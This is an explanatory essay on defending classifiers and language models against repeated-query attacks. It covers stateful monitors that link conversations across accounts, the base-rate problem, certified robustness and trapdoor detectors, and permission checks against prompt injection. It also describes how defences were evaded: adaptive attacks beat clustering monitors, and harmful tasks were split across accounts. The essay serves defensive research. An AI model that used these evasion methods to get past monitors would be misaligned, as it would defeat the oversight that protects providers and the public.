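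A defender can respond by flagging queries that are less alike, but this also catches more innocent users. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper bounds on the share of attacks that a broad class of these detectors can catch. The bounds depend on the false positive rate, which is the share of innocent queries flagged.

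Security cameras are a common source of false positives because they produce nearly identical pictures all day. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, try to distinguish these pictures from attacks by looking for trends in the classifier's scores over time. An attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers, so the score for the original class tends to drift as the attack progresses. Lee and colleagues expect the scores for camera pictures to vary without such a trend. Their detector groups similar queries. Once a group has at least 15, the detector runs a standard statistical test for correlation between successive scores and flags the group only if it finds a correlation.

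The table shows their average results over five attacks, as percentages of attack queries detected and innocent queries wrongly flagged.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, detected | CIFAR-10, wrongly flagged | ImageNet, detected | ImageNet, wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, default settings | 97 | 31 | 91 | 42 |
| Blacklight, tuned for this test | 67 | 0 | 54 | 0 |
| Lee and colleagues | 100 | 0 | 100 | 6 |

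Blacklight's default settings look worse here than they would on most services, because 2,000 of the 7,000 innocent images were camera pictures. Tuning removed the false positives, but Blacklight then missed a third of attack queries on one dataset and almost half on the other. The new detector avoided this trade-off in the test, though its assumption about innocent images will not always hold. For example, the scores will drift without any attack if a car slowly approaches a camera.

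### Linking conversations across accounts

Monitoring a language model is harder. Attackers can reword a request freely, so the monitor has to compare meanings instead of pixels. Similarity is also weaker evidence of an attack, because honest users often send a chatbot similar requests, as Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*. So after grouping similar requests, the monitor still has to judge whether the group is harmful.

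Attackers can also split a harmful task into harmless-looking parts and give them to different accounts. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav et al., 2026) cites a 2025 case in which attackers used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, against thirty victims. The attackers split the operation into tasks that looked like ordinary defensive work, and Anthropic uncovered it by piecing together evidence from separate sessions.

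Brown and colleagues built a monitor that looks for such connections while the conversations are still going on. It starts with an ordinary monitor, a language model that reads one conversation and scores it for suspiciousness from 0 to 1. Another model converts the conversation into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The system then adds the conversation to the group with the nearest average embedding, or starts a new group if none is close enough. Comparing it with group averages is much faster than comparing it with every earlier conversation.

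The system keeps a record of each group's most suspicious conversations, without duplicates. It escalates a request to a second language model if the request itself looks fairly suspicious, or if the highest scores in its group add up to more than a threshold. With a threshold of 2, for instance, six conversations from different accounts that scored 0.4 each would be enough, even if none justified a refusal on its own. The second model reads the related conversations together and decides whether to allow or refuse the latest request. Because the system escalates so few requests, about 99 per cent of traffic has almost no extra delay.

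Brown and colleagues used hacking exercises as the attacks. One language model divided up each task and passed the parts, disguised as routine engineering work, to separate copies of GPT-5.2. At modest false positive rates, an ordinary monitor caught only about 20 per cent of these attacks, although it caught nearly all attacks that divided a task within a single conversation.

The researchers then mixed the attack conversations with 10 or 100 times as many harmless ones. They defined a campaign as all the conversations that served one attack, and counted it as caught if the monitor refused at least one of its harmful requests. They counted a harmless conversation as a false positive if it contained a refusal.

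| Harmless conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Campaigns caught, per cent | False positives, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | ordinary | 75.0 | 2.72 |
| 10 | stateful | 81.1–87.2 | 2.35–3.09 |
| 100 | ordinary | 55 | 1.47 |
| 100 | stateful | 65.8 | 1.47 |
| 100 | ordinary | 85.0 | 9.01 |
| 100 | stateful | 85.0 | 4.30 |

Linking conversations helped at both ratios. With 100 harmless conversations per attack conversation, the stateful monitor caught 85 per cent of campaigns with less than half as many false positives as the ordinary one. But to catch that many, it refused at least one request in 4.3 per cent of harmless conversations, a higher rate than when attacks were more common. Brown and colleagues also report that the stateful monitor caught attacks about 30 per cent earlier. The measure is lenient for both monitors, because a campaign counts as caught after one refusal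 even if the attacker rewords the request and carries on.

The monitor also helped against people developing jailbreaks. Over two months, six testers who could see how it worked made more than 100,000 attacks on successive versions. They tended to reuse variants of the same jailbreak across sessions, even when they changed accounts. The monitor flagged their harmful requests more often when there was more related activity in other sessions. Brown and colleagues revised the design in response to weaknesses the testers found, but accept that a determined attacker can still hide some of the evidence.

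### Why most alarms can be false

Attacks on a popular service are probably much rarer than one conversation in a hundred, and the rarer they are, the larger the share of alarms that are false. Suppose a service handles a million harmless conversations and 100 attack conversations a day, and its monitor flags 1.47 per cent of the harmless ones and 65.8 per cent of the attacks. These rates come from the table, although the 65.8 per cent strictly applies to whole campaigns. The monitor then flags about 14,700 harmless conversations and 66 attack conversations, so only about one alarm in 224 is correct.

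If there were only 100 harmless conversations for each attack conversation, almost a third of the same monitor's alarms would be correct. In general, if a share *r* of conversations are attacks, and the monitor flags a share *t* of attacks and a share *f* of harmless conversations, the share of alarms that are correct is

*rt*/(*rt* + (1 − *r*)*f*).

When *r* is very small, this is roughly *r* times *t*/*f*, so if attacks become ten times rarer, the share of alarms that are correct also falls about tenfold. This is the base-rate problem. For half the alarms in the example to be correct, the monitor would have to flag only about one in 15,000 harmless conversations.

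Researchers usually report results at much higher false positive rates. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a small classifier that reads a language model's internal values as the model runs. In a test, it detected 93.1 per cent of harmful passages when calibrated to flag at most 5 per cent of harmless records. A rate of 5 per cent would mean 50,000 false alarms a day on the imagined service. That may be acceptable if an alarm only triggers a closer look, but not if it closes an account.

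A second check can remove many of the false alarms. If it kept 90 per cent of the correct alarms and 1 per cent of the false ones, about 59 correct and 147 false alarms would remain, so more than a quarter of the remaining alarms would be correct. The improvement would probably be smaller in practice, because the two monitors are likely to misclassify many of the same conversations.

Counting alarms over time can help even more if the provider knows which conversations belong to the same person. Suppose the provider reviews an account after ten alarms in 100 conversations. If errors are independent and the false positive rate is 1.47 per cent, only two or three honest users in a million would reach ten alarms. An attacker would almost certainly reach ten even if the monitor flagged only a fifth of their conversations. Real errors are less evenly spread, since a security researcher may trigger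 false alarms every day. The larger problem is that an attacker can spread 100 conversations across 100 accounts, so that no account has more than one alarm.

### When attackers adapt

Grouping conversations by content is meant to solve this problem without relying on accounts. Sabolić and colleagues tested this against automated searches for jailbreaks, including the method behind the February 2026 result. Their defender used Brown and colleagues' design and saw only the queries. Grouping similar queries reduced the success rate of the February method from 77 to 0 per cent, and that of another automated search from 80 to 9 per cent. But attacks that the researchers adapted to the grouping succeeded up to 100 per cent of the time.

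An attack counted as successful in these tests if the monitor let a harmful request through, whether or not a language model would then have given a useful answer. The monitor consisted of general-purpose models with written instructions, and a company could train specialised ones instead. It blocked 3.5 per cent of harmless queries even without an attack designed to cause false alarms, compared with 0.35 per cent when it judged each query separately. Sabolić and colleagues still consider stateful monitoring promising, and note that systems which link queries in other ways may not have the same weaknesses.

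*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao et al., 2026) proves that no monitor can combine strong protection with a low rate of wrongly blocked requests when attackers can retry and use identities the service cannot link. This suggests that better grouping by content cannot fully solve the problem, although the proof concerns harmful tasks split into harmless-looking requests, not searches for a decision boundary.

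Probing is hard to detect because the same request can be harmless or part of an attack, depending on what the sender does with the answer. Suppose eleven accounts ask the same question, ten out of ordinary interest and one for an attack. If nothing else distinguishes the accounts, a rule that blocks the attacker half the time also blocks each of the other ten half the time. A more capable monitor would interpret the question better, but it still couldn't identify the attacker's account.

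Sun and colleagues also describe a case in which monitoring works well. If honest users keep the same recognisable accounts while the attacker uses new ones and cannot retry, the service can treat unfamiliar accounts more strictly. The protection then comes from what the service knows about its users rather than from the text of their requests.

### Signals from outside the queries

Sun and colleagues say that measures such as payment, reputation, rate limits and reliable links between identities could get round their result. Some make new accounts more expensive, and others make them easier to link to old ones. The measures also make the service less accessible to honest users and can reduce their privacy.

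Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives an idea of how many accounts a well-funded attacker can obtain. Distillation means training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers, much as Tramèr and colleagues copied small classifiers. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had made over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of fewer than 700 per account. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Whenever Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it. If an attack on an image classifier takes 200 accounts, as Chen and colleagues estimated, a network of that size could supply a hundred attacks.

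Individual prompts could look harmless, but Anthropic noticed variations of them arriving tens of thousands of times. To identify who was responsible, it also used IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other companies. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in a coordinated pattern, and metadata from Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training, but the campaign still accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges. The announcement doesn't state how many honest customers lost their accounts by mistake, so it gives little indication of the detectors' false positive rate.

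Anthropic says it has since built tools to detect coordinated activity across many accounts, and shares technical evidence with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities. It has also tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes fraudsters had exploited most.

According to *Identity verification on Claude*, Anthropic is introducing identity checks for a few uses and may ask users to verify their identity when they try to access certain capabilities. Individuals need a physical government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Someone who verifies an organisation must also give its legal name, address and registration number. Anthropic may ban accounts for repeated violations of its rules, and users can appeal. A banned user can get a new email address far more easily than a new passport, but might still pass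 the check with a stolen or borrowed document.

OpenAI applies stricter checks to people who want its models to refuse fewer cybersecurity requests. Its *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as the first OpenAI model to reach "Critical" on the company's scale of cybersecurity capability. At that level, a model with the right tools can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Astra is widely available, but its most advanced cybersecurity help is restricted.

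The restricted programme, Daybreak, has two levels, Blue and Red. Blue members get fewer refusals from the models GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but only Red members get fewer from Astra. Organisations apply through a separate process. OpenAI requires individual applicants to have a paid plan, verify their identity and register a physical security key, a small device used for signing in. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that the identity check includes a government ID. The sign-in credential cannot be copied from the key, which makes it harder to steal a verified account or share it among many people.

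OpenAI can still block requests from users it has approved, and it withdraws access from individuals whose security settings no longer qualify. The checks also burden legitimate users. Daybreak isn't available in every region, and after an error in its verification process, OpenAI removed some Blue members' access and asked them to apply again.

These identity checks mainly control access to particular capabilities. People without Daybreak approval can still use ChatGPT, so an attacker can probe its standard safeguards from ordinary accounts. To recognise that attacker after a ban, the provider must rely on weaker evidence, such as payment details, internet addresses and patterns of use.

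## Which protections do not weaken as queries accumulate?

An attacker with unlimited queries may eventually be able to predict every answer a classifier gives, so a lasting protection has to work even against someone who already knows the answers. For a linear filter with weights *w* and threshold *t*, the straight-line distance from a page *x* to the decision boundary is |*w*·*x* − *t*|/‖*w*‖, where ‖*w*‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. If the eleven warning signs in the invented phishing filter are treated as measurements on a continuous scale, a page that scores 11 against the threshold of 5.5 is 0.89 units from the boundary in the lopsided filter and 1.66 units in the even one. The attacker has to move the page at least that far to get it accepted, however much they know about the filter, so spreading the weights evenly nearly doubles the minimum change needed.

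A certified guarantee is a proof that no input within a stated distance of a given input changes the decision. Deep networks have no simple formula for such a guarantee. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) reports that methods that checked a network exactly had not worked on networks with more than about 100,000 internal values.

### Averaging over noise

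Cohen and colleagues got round this by analysing a vote instead of the network. Randomised smoothing returns the class that wins a vote over noisy copies of an image. Call the classifier that labels each copy the base classifier, *f*, and let σ be the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise added to each pixel. Suppose *f* picks the winning class with probability at least *p*A and any other class with probability at most *p*B. The smoothed classifier then gives the same answer for every image within a straight-line distance of

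*R* = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(*p*A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*B)).

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into standard deviations from the mean of the normal curve. For σ = 0.5, *p*A = 0.99 and *p*B = 0.01, Φ⁻¹(*p*A) is about 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(*p*B) is about −2.33, so *R* is about 1.16.

The proof is based on the worst case. Moving an image by a distance *d* also moves the cloud of noisy copies around it, but the old and new clouds overlap. Cohen and colleagues showed that the chance of picking the original class falls most for a linear base classifier whose boundary is at right angles to the direction of the move. With two classes, this classifier's chance falls from *p*A to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*A) − *d*/σ). In the example, it falls from 99 per cent to 91 per cent at a distance of 0.5, 63 per cent at 1.0, and 50 per cent at 1.16, where the vote is tied. Any other classifier that starts at 99 per cent does at least as well.

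The result assumes nothing about how the network works. The radius is also the largest possible without further information, because for any larger change, some classifier with the same probabilities would give a different answer.

The smoothed classifier is an average over all possible noise draws, so it is a fixed function. The proof holds even if the attacker knows the network, the noise level and the answer to every possible query. Most other randomised defences depend on the attacker not knowing the next random draw.

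A real system has to estimate the average from a limited number of copies, which brings back some of the risk from retrying. Cohen and colleagues' prediction method abstains when the vote is close, and otherwise returns the wrong class with probability at most α, for example 0.001. That limit applies to each query, so an attacker who keeps resubmitting an image could eventually get a wrong answer. The risk is greatest near the edge of the certified radius, where the vote is almost tied.

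A defender can avoid most of this risk by relying on a smaller radius. In the example, the network still picks the right class for at least 90 per cent of noisy copies of any image within 0.52 of the original. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that a vote of 100 copies picks the wrong class is below one in ten trillion. Near the edge of the full radius, an attacker can also make the classifier abstain most of the time, which is a problem for a service that must give an answer.

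### What a certificate costs

The table gives results for ImageNet. Certified accuracy is the percentage of images that the smoothed classifier gets right and can certify to the stated distance.

| Certified distance | Noise level σ | Ordinary accuracy, per cent | Certified accuracy, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67 | 49 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57 | 37 |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44 | 12 |

More noise allows a larger certified distance but hides more of the picture. The distances are also small. A change of 1.0 can alter one colour value by the full range of 255, or 1,000 values by 8 each.

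Certifying one ImageNet image took 100,000 noisy copies and 110 seconds. Even if every copy gets the same class, a sample of that size can certify a distance of at most just under 4σ, because it cannot prove that the probability of that class is exactly 1. Predicting a class without certifying it took only 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but the classifier abstained on 12 per cent of images at σ = 0.25.

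A certificate covers only inputs within its radius, so it does little against an attacker who will accept any error. The classifier in the second row fails to give the right answer for 43 per cent of ordinary images, and such an attacker can send images until an error occurs. A certificate also shows only that the answer stays the same, not that the answer is right. If a smoothed filter wrongly accepts a phishing page, it may well be certified to accept every similar page.

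Smoothing is therefore most useful against a targeted attacker who can make only small changes. Even then, numerical distance only roughly measures what matters to the attacker, because shifting a picture slightly to one side can change thousands of pixels without changing what a person sees.

### Larger models and text

*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) applies randomized smoothing to models that read both images and text. It describes smoothing as the most scalable certification method, but impractical for large models of this kind, because each certificate takes tens to hundreds of thousands of samples and each answer can take a long time to generate. The paper examines how the certified radius and accuracy depend on the number of samples, with the aim of using fewer. It reports certified robustness against jailbreaks that alter an image, but does not cover changes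 to the text.

Text needs another kind of noise, because adding a small number to a word makes no sense. *CluCERT* (2025) randomly masks some words, replaces them with words of similar meaning, and takes the most common classification of the results. *AdaptDel* (2025) instead uses random deletion at an adaptable rate.

Suppose, in a simplified version of such a guarantee, that the defender hides each word with probability *q* and the attacker replaces *k* words. With probability *q*^*k*, all the replaced words are hidden and the classifier receives the same input as it would without the attack. The chance of the right class therefore falls by at most 1 − *q*^*k*. If the classifier is right 99 per cent of the time with nine words in ten hidden, the right class keeps its majority after any six replacements. If the defender hides only half the words, the same calculation does not guarantee safety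 against even one replacement.

*CluCERT* likewise addresses sparse changes to individual words. This may suit a filter for documents in which an attacker can alter only a few words, but it offers little against jailbreaks, where the attacker can write the whole request.

### Information the deployed model never uses

Queries reveal only what affects the answers, so Sethi and colleagues proposed keeping some informative features out of the classifier and using them to detect attacks. To test this, they hid a random half of the features in each of their five datasets, trained an ensemble of 50 models on the rest, and ran the high-confidence version of the anchor points attack against it. They also trained a separate model on the hidden half and counted how many attack inputs it would have accepted.

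The attack still got past the deployed ensemble about 99 per cent of the time. The results differed in how many of the successful inputs caused models trained on different features to disagree.

| Dataset | Accuracy with all features, per cent | Accuracy with half hidden, per cent | Disputed share, all features | Disputed share, half hidden | Attacks that fool the hidden-feature model, per cent |
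|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 100 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 67 |
| Mouse movements | 100 | 100 | 0.002 | 0.08 | 65 |
| Phishing | 93.1 | 89.4 | 0.19 | 0.56 | 47 |
| Digits 0 and 8 | 97.1 | 95.1 | 0.22 | 0.65 | 32 |
| Digits 1 and 7 | 99.5 | 94.9 | 0.16 | 0.52 | 32 |

Hiding features lowered accuracy by at most 4.6 percentage points and raised the disputed share by 0.28 on average. The hidden-feature model would have rejected between a third and two thirds of the attack inputs. It was least useful on the synthetic data and the mouse movements, where about two thirds of the attacks also looked legitimate on the hidden features, even though the answers gave the attacker no information about what values to use.

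The features stay hidden only as long as the defender does not visibly act on them. If the company blocks every page that the hidden-feature model rejects, that model becomes part of the filter and the attacker can learn it through queries. Closing an account because of the hidden features also gives away information. The company can safely use them to notice an attack, clean its training data and prepare a new model. They stop being hidden when the new model starts using them, so each set of features works as a reserve only once.

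Sethi and colleagues argue that the design respects Kerckhoffs's principle, because the attacker knows about all the features and is misled only about which of them matter. They write that the classification model includes all the features, but in their experiment they removed half of them before training.

A better test is what stays secret from an attacker who knows the method. The choice of which features to hide is not a reliable secret, even though there are about 8 trillion ways to choose 23 features out of 46. The attacker can start from a page near the decision boundary, change one feature at a time, and suspect that some of the features that never affect the answer are the hidden ones. The filter's answers still won't reveal what values the hidden features should have, but the attacker can get those from legitimate pages, which are public. Hiding features therefore withstands any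 number of queries, but not an attacker who can learn those values from other sources.

An attacker who copies a whole legitimate page copies its hidden features too, without having to work out which they are. Suppose the attacker starts from a real login page and has to alter five of its 46 features to make it steal passwords. If the company has hidden a random half, the hidden features will include two or three altered values on average and about 20 legitimate ones, so the hidden-feature model may well accept the page. The anchor points attack is easier to catch because it changes features by random amounts, including features that have no effect on the answers. The mimicry attack on PDFrate, which made malicious files resemble particular harmless ones, was closer to copying.

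Hidden features are therefore most useful when an attack has to disturb them, as malware has to disturb its conserved features. But those features also do the most to make the deployed model hard to evade, so withholding them from it for use in detection weakens the model.

### Traps inside the model

A defender can also add false weaknesses, or honeypots, for the attacker to find. In *Gotta Catch 'Em All*, Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2019) built honeypots they call trapdoors into image classifiers. For each class, they chose a faint pattern of small squares and trained the network to assign any image with that pattern to that class. The pattern then acts as a shortcut to the class, so an attacker who searches for a small change that makes the network classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign is likely to find one that the network processes much like the speed limit pattern.

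The network converts every image into a list of internal values before it chooses a class. Shan and colleagues averaged these lists across images with each pattern and called the result the trapdoor's signature. They flagged any new image whose internal values pointed in nearly the same direction as a signature. With the threshold set to flag 5 per cent of harmless images, the detector caught at least 94 per cent of attacks from six standard methods. The trapdoors lowered ordinary accuracy by at most 1.04 percentage points.

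This design has an unusual advantage against attackers who rely on queries, because an attacker who trains a copy of the classifier on its answers also copies the trapdoors. In Shan and colleagues' test on a traffic-sign classifier, the detector caught over 95 per cent of the attacks designed on such copies. Detection was more reliable when the attacker knew the model better.

The protection works only if the attacker does not try to avoid the signature. Carlini (2020), in *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, used an attack that tried both to get the image misclassified and to keep its internal values away from the signature. This reduced detection to 0 per cent, even with the threshold set to flag 10 per cent of harmless images. The work took two and a half hours from the first look at the code.

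Keeping the signature secret didn't help either, because an attacker with a copy of the model can estimate it. Ordinary attacks fall into the trap, so the attacker can run several of them and average the internal values they produce. The better the trap works, the more accurate this estimate is.

Shan and colleagues responded by comparing only a random 5 per cent of the internal values each time and by adding several trapdoors per class. On handwritten digits, this sampling cut the success rate from nearly 90 per cent to about 40 per cent for an attacker who knew the signature. Carlini did not test the amended version and therefore calls the result a partial break.

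Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, later attacked a version with random selection. At each step, their method works only on the goal it hasn't yet reached, and removes any part of the step that would undo progress on the other goal. With the detector set to flag 5 per cent of harmless images, the attack succeeded on 100 per cent of images. Shan and colleagues, who developed the defence, had reported 2 per cent for the same size of change. They confirmed that the altered images evaded their detector.

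These attackers had the model's parameters, and Bryniarski and colleagues assumed that the attacker also had full access to the detector. An attacker who sees only the model's answers would have a harder task. But if the service visibly rejects flagged images, the attacker learns something about the detector from each rejection, so trapdoors offer no guarantee against unlimited queries.

### Permission checks outside the model

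Developers can protect AI agents, which use tools such as email or a database on a user's behalf, in another way. They can assume that a prompt injection will sometimes succeed, and limit what the model can do when that happens. The model proposes an action, and a separate program with fixed rules decides whether to carry it out. For instance, if the user asked to send a summary to one colleague, the program can block email to anyone else. The program doesn't read the attacker's text, so no wording can change how it applies its rules.

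Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, compared such checks with defences that rely on the model. They wrote 13 tasks for an agent with 12 simulated tools and hid malicious instructions in the material it had to read. The strictest permission check allowed only the actions the user's task required and blocked the agent from sending out confidential data. A weaker one checked the details of each action, such as the recipient's address, against general rules.

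Aljumaily and colleagues tested two small open models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, with 156 attacks on each combination of model and defence. The table gives the percentage of attacks that achieved the attacker's goal. They calculated the figures for ten attempts from the measured success rates on each task, assuming that the attempts are independent and that the attacker uses the most effective type of attack.

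| Defence | 1.5B, one attempt | 1.5B, ten attempts | 7B, one attempt | 7B, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66 | 99 | 86 | 100 |
| Warning in the model's instructions | 65 | 91 | 55 | 85 |
| Warning, with untrusted text marked | 42 | 84 | 40 | 60 |
| Untrusted text marked, with a detector | 10 | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| General permission rules | 9 | 23 | 22 | 23 |
| Permissions limited to the task | 1 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

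The strictest check stopped almost all attacks, although the models often proposed the attacker's action. With this check in place, the smaller model proposed it in 64 per cent of the 156 attacks and the larger in 84 per cent, but only 2 attacks succeeded against the smaller model and 12 against the larger. All the successes came from one task, in which the agent had permission to write a pressure report and the attacker got it to write a false one. Because this was only one of 13 tasks, the success rate levels off at about 8 per cent however often the attacker tries. The check can block actions the task doesn't require, but it can't detect a false report that the agent has permission to write.

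On the larger model, the detector stopped every attack, which the strictest check did not. But these attacks came from a fixed list, and adaptive attacks got past most of the detectors that Nasr and colleagues tested in 2025. A detector that has stopped every attack so far may fail on the next one, whereas the permission check's limit depends only on its rules.

That limit depends on the quality of the rules and the code that enforces them, and an attacker with many attempts can search both for gaps. Aljumaily and colleagues collected 33 variants of harmful actions, including misleading web addresses and extra recipients hidden in a list. A simple list of permitted tools let through 27, a basic check of the details 18, a more careful version 6, and the task-specific check 1. In a simulation with up to 25 attempts, an attacker who tried such variants succeeded 85 per cent of the time against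 the basic check and 31 per cent against the careful one.

The evidence from real models is limited. Aljumaily and colleagues wrote all 13 tasks themselves, used two small models, and did not test attacks that adapted to the defences. The strictest check used the same list of permitted actions as the program that scored the results, so its success was partly guaranteed by the design. A company would have to write its own rules and would probably miss some.

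Human approval weakens as queries accumulate, because an attacker can keep retrying until the reviewer makes a mistake. In Aljumaily and colleagues' simulation, which did not test real reviewers, an agent fully controlled by an attacker always got a severely harmful action past the reviewer when there was no permission check. Automatically refusing every request after the first in each session cut the attacker's success rate to 17 per cent.

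### What a proof covers

Shkolnikov (2026), in *Composable Trust for Language Models*, proves a guarantee that does not weaken as queries accumulate, for a system that assigns trust by source. An input's rank depends on the channel it arrived on, not on its content. The operator's instructions rank highest, followed by the user's request, retrieved documents and web pages. Anything derived from several sources gets the lowest rank among them, so mixing a web page into a trusted document cannot make the page more trusted. The system carries out an action only if the inputs that control that action rank high enough.

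Because the number of ranks is finite, a program could check the possibilities one by one. Shkolnikov checked 8,729 input configurations and found none in which an untrusted source could change the authorised task or trigger an action. Since combining inputs can only lower their rank, the result extends to chains of any length. The proof assumes that the operator labels the channels correctly and that nobody has tampered with the program that enforces the ranks.

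The proof does not cover the text that the model writes. To protect that text, the system first has the model remove commands from less trusted material, then marks each passage with its trust rank. On new test material, this raised the share of injections that failed from 27 to 94 per cent and lowered the quality of ordinary answers by about 4 per cent. Against an adaptive attacker with ten attempts per scenario, 87 per cent of injections failed. In one successful injection, the model wrote a haiku about the relationship between two characters instead of summarising it.

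These tests were small and used one model, Gemma 4 26B. The 87 per cent figure comes from 30 scenarios and has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 70 to 95 per cent. No unauthorised action occurred in the 12 attempts during the adaptive attacks, or in eight further scenarios that Shkolnikov checked without running the model. Twelve attempts are too few to rule out a true failure rate of about 20 per cent, so the case for the guarantee depends on the proof.

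Permission checks can also stop an agent from doing useful work. Aljumaily and colleagues cite CaMeL, a 2025 system that enforces such rules with provable security. It solved 77 per cent of the tasks in a standard benchmark, compared with 84 per cent for an unprotected agent. Some tasks need information from an untrusted source. If a user asks an agent to pay an emailed invoice, the account number has to come from that email. A rule against using it would block the payment, but without that rule a fraudster could supply the number.

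Permission checks protect against harmful actions, so they do little against jailbreaks, where the harm is in the answer itself. A chatbot can explain how to make a weapon without using any tools, so the developer still has to rely on the model's refusals and on classifiers that read the text.

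## Is it worth raising the attacker's cost?

The main objection to Sethi and colleagues' claim about persistent attackers is that no real attacker has unlimited resources, so a defence that only multiplies the attacker's work may be enough. In *Real Attackers Don’t Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) accept that any attacker can succeed with sufficient resources, but say that security aims to raise the attacker's costs, either by demanding more resources or by making failure more painful. Anthropic's Mrinank Sharma defends the company's classifiers in similar terms in MIT Technology Review's *Anthropic has a new way to protect large language models against jailbreaks* (2025), saying that no system is perfect but that requiring enough effort "deters a lot of people".

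### The attacker's account

An attacker who wants to make a profit should go ahead if

*G* > *Qc* + (*F*/*k*)*a* + *rL*.

Here *G* is the expected gain, *Q* the number of queries and *c* the price of each. *F* is the number of queries that the service flags as malicious, *k* the number of flags that closes an account, and *a* the price of a new account. The last term is the risk of getting caught, where *r* is the probability and *L* the resulting loss.

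A hypothetical attack that needs 500,000 queries at $0.0005 each, about the price per query in the $330 search of February 2026, would cost $250 in queries. If the service flags half of the queries and closes each account after 100 flags, the attacker also needs 2,500 accounts, which add $12,500 at $5 each. Each of the last four rows below makes one change to the second row.

| Defence | Queries | Accounts | Total |
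|---|---|---|---|
| No account closures | $250 | – | $250 |
| Closure after 100 flags, new accounts cost $5 | $250 | $12,500 | $12,750 |
| Price per query doubled | $500 | $12,500 | $13,000 |
| Noise that makes the attack need 2.8 times as many queries | $700 | $35,000 | $35,700 |
| Closure after 10 flags | $250 | $125,000 | $125,250 |
| New accounts cost $50 | $250 | $125,000 | $125,250 |

The defender can change the account term more than any other. To match the second row through prices alone, the company would have to charge everyone, including honest customers, 51 times as much per query. Noise would add only $450 to the attacker's bill without account closures, but it adds almost $23,000 with them, because the extra queries also produce extra flags. Randomisation is therefore worth more to a defender who already makes failed queries expensive.

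The risk of getting caught can outweigh all the attacker's other costs. A 1 per cent chance of losing $1 million is an expected loss of $10,000. But the risk depends mostly on police and courts, and an attacker in another country may not worry about it.

The attacker's gain can also grow faster than the cost. An attacker who finds a universal jailbreak for $12,750 and uses or sells it 1,000 times has paid $12.75 per use. Sophos, a security company, points out that many businesses build chatbots on the same model, so one jailbreak could work against all of them. It proposes "LLM salting", which makes small changes to each deployment's behaviour to stop attackers from reusing a jailbreak.

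### Avoiding the expensive queries

Attackers can respond by changing which queries they send. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr argue in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (2023) that researchers should count flagged queries separately because these harm the attacker far more than other queries do. When they ran five existing label-only attacks on an ImageNet classifier, between 50 and 84 per cent of the queries returned the label the attacker was trying to avoid, and a real filter would have flagged those queries.

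The paper's title refers to a puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall without breaking many eggs. Suppose the decision boundary lies at one of 10,000 points between an accepted image and a rejected one. Binary search finds it in about 14 queries, of which about seven are flagged. The attacker could instead start at the accepted image and move one point at a time until the first rejection, which takes 5,000 queries on average, but only one is flagged. A compromise is to move 100 points at a time until the first rejection, then search the last step point by point. This takes about 100 queries on average, of which two are flagged.

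The best search for the attacker depends on how many queries a flag is equivalent to. If a flag is equivalent to 100 queries, binary search takes the equivalent of about 700 queries, the two-stage search 300 and the one-point search 5,100. If a flag is equivalent to 10,000 queries, the totals are about 70,000, 20,000 and 15,000.

Debenedetti and colleagues used such methods to cut the number of flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3. At realistic prices, attacks that limit the change to each pixel became cheaper overall. For attacks that limit the straight-line distance from the original image, the stealthiest versions needed at least 350 times as many unflagged queries, which would rarely be worth it.

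They also attacked a commercial detector of sexual images, using 200 pictures. The ordinary attack took 225 queries, of which 172 were flagged, and the stealthier one took 311, of which 79 were flagged. The detector didn't penalise flagged queries, so they estimated the cost on a platform with rules like Meta's, which restrict an account after seven violations. The stealthier attack would need about 12 accounts instead of 25. At the invented price of $5 per account, that is $60 instead of $125, and neither amount would deter anyone with much to gain from getting the image through.

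Searching in tiny steps sends long runs of nearly identical images, which stateful monitoring is designed to detect. These figures do not account for that disadvantage. A service that both closes accounts for rejected queries and compares queries with one another makes it harder for the attacker to limit either rejected queries or similar ones.

### What real attackers do

Real systems also give attackers worse information than most experiments do. Apruzzese and colleagues, one of whom worked at Meta, describe four layers of defence against spam on Facebook. The first looks for automated activity and stops attackers who send many queries in a short time. The second checks whether an account obtained its access legitimately, the third looks for behaviour unlike that of normal users, and only the fourth classifies the content. Spammers usually can't tell which layer blocked them, and the same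 post may get different responses at different times.

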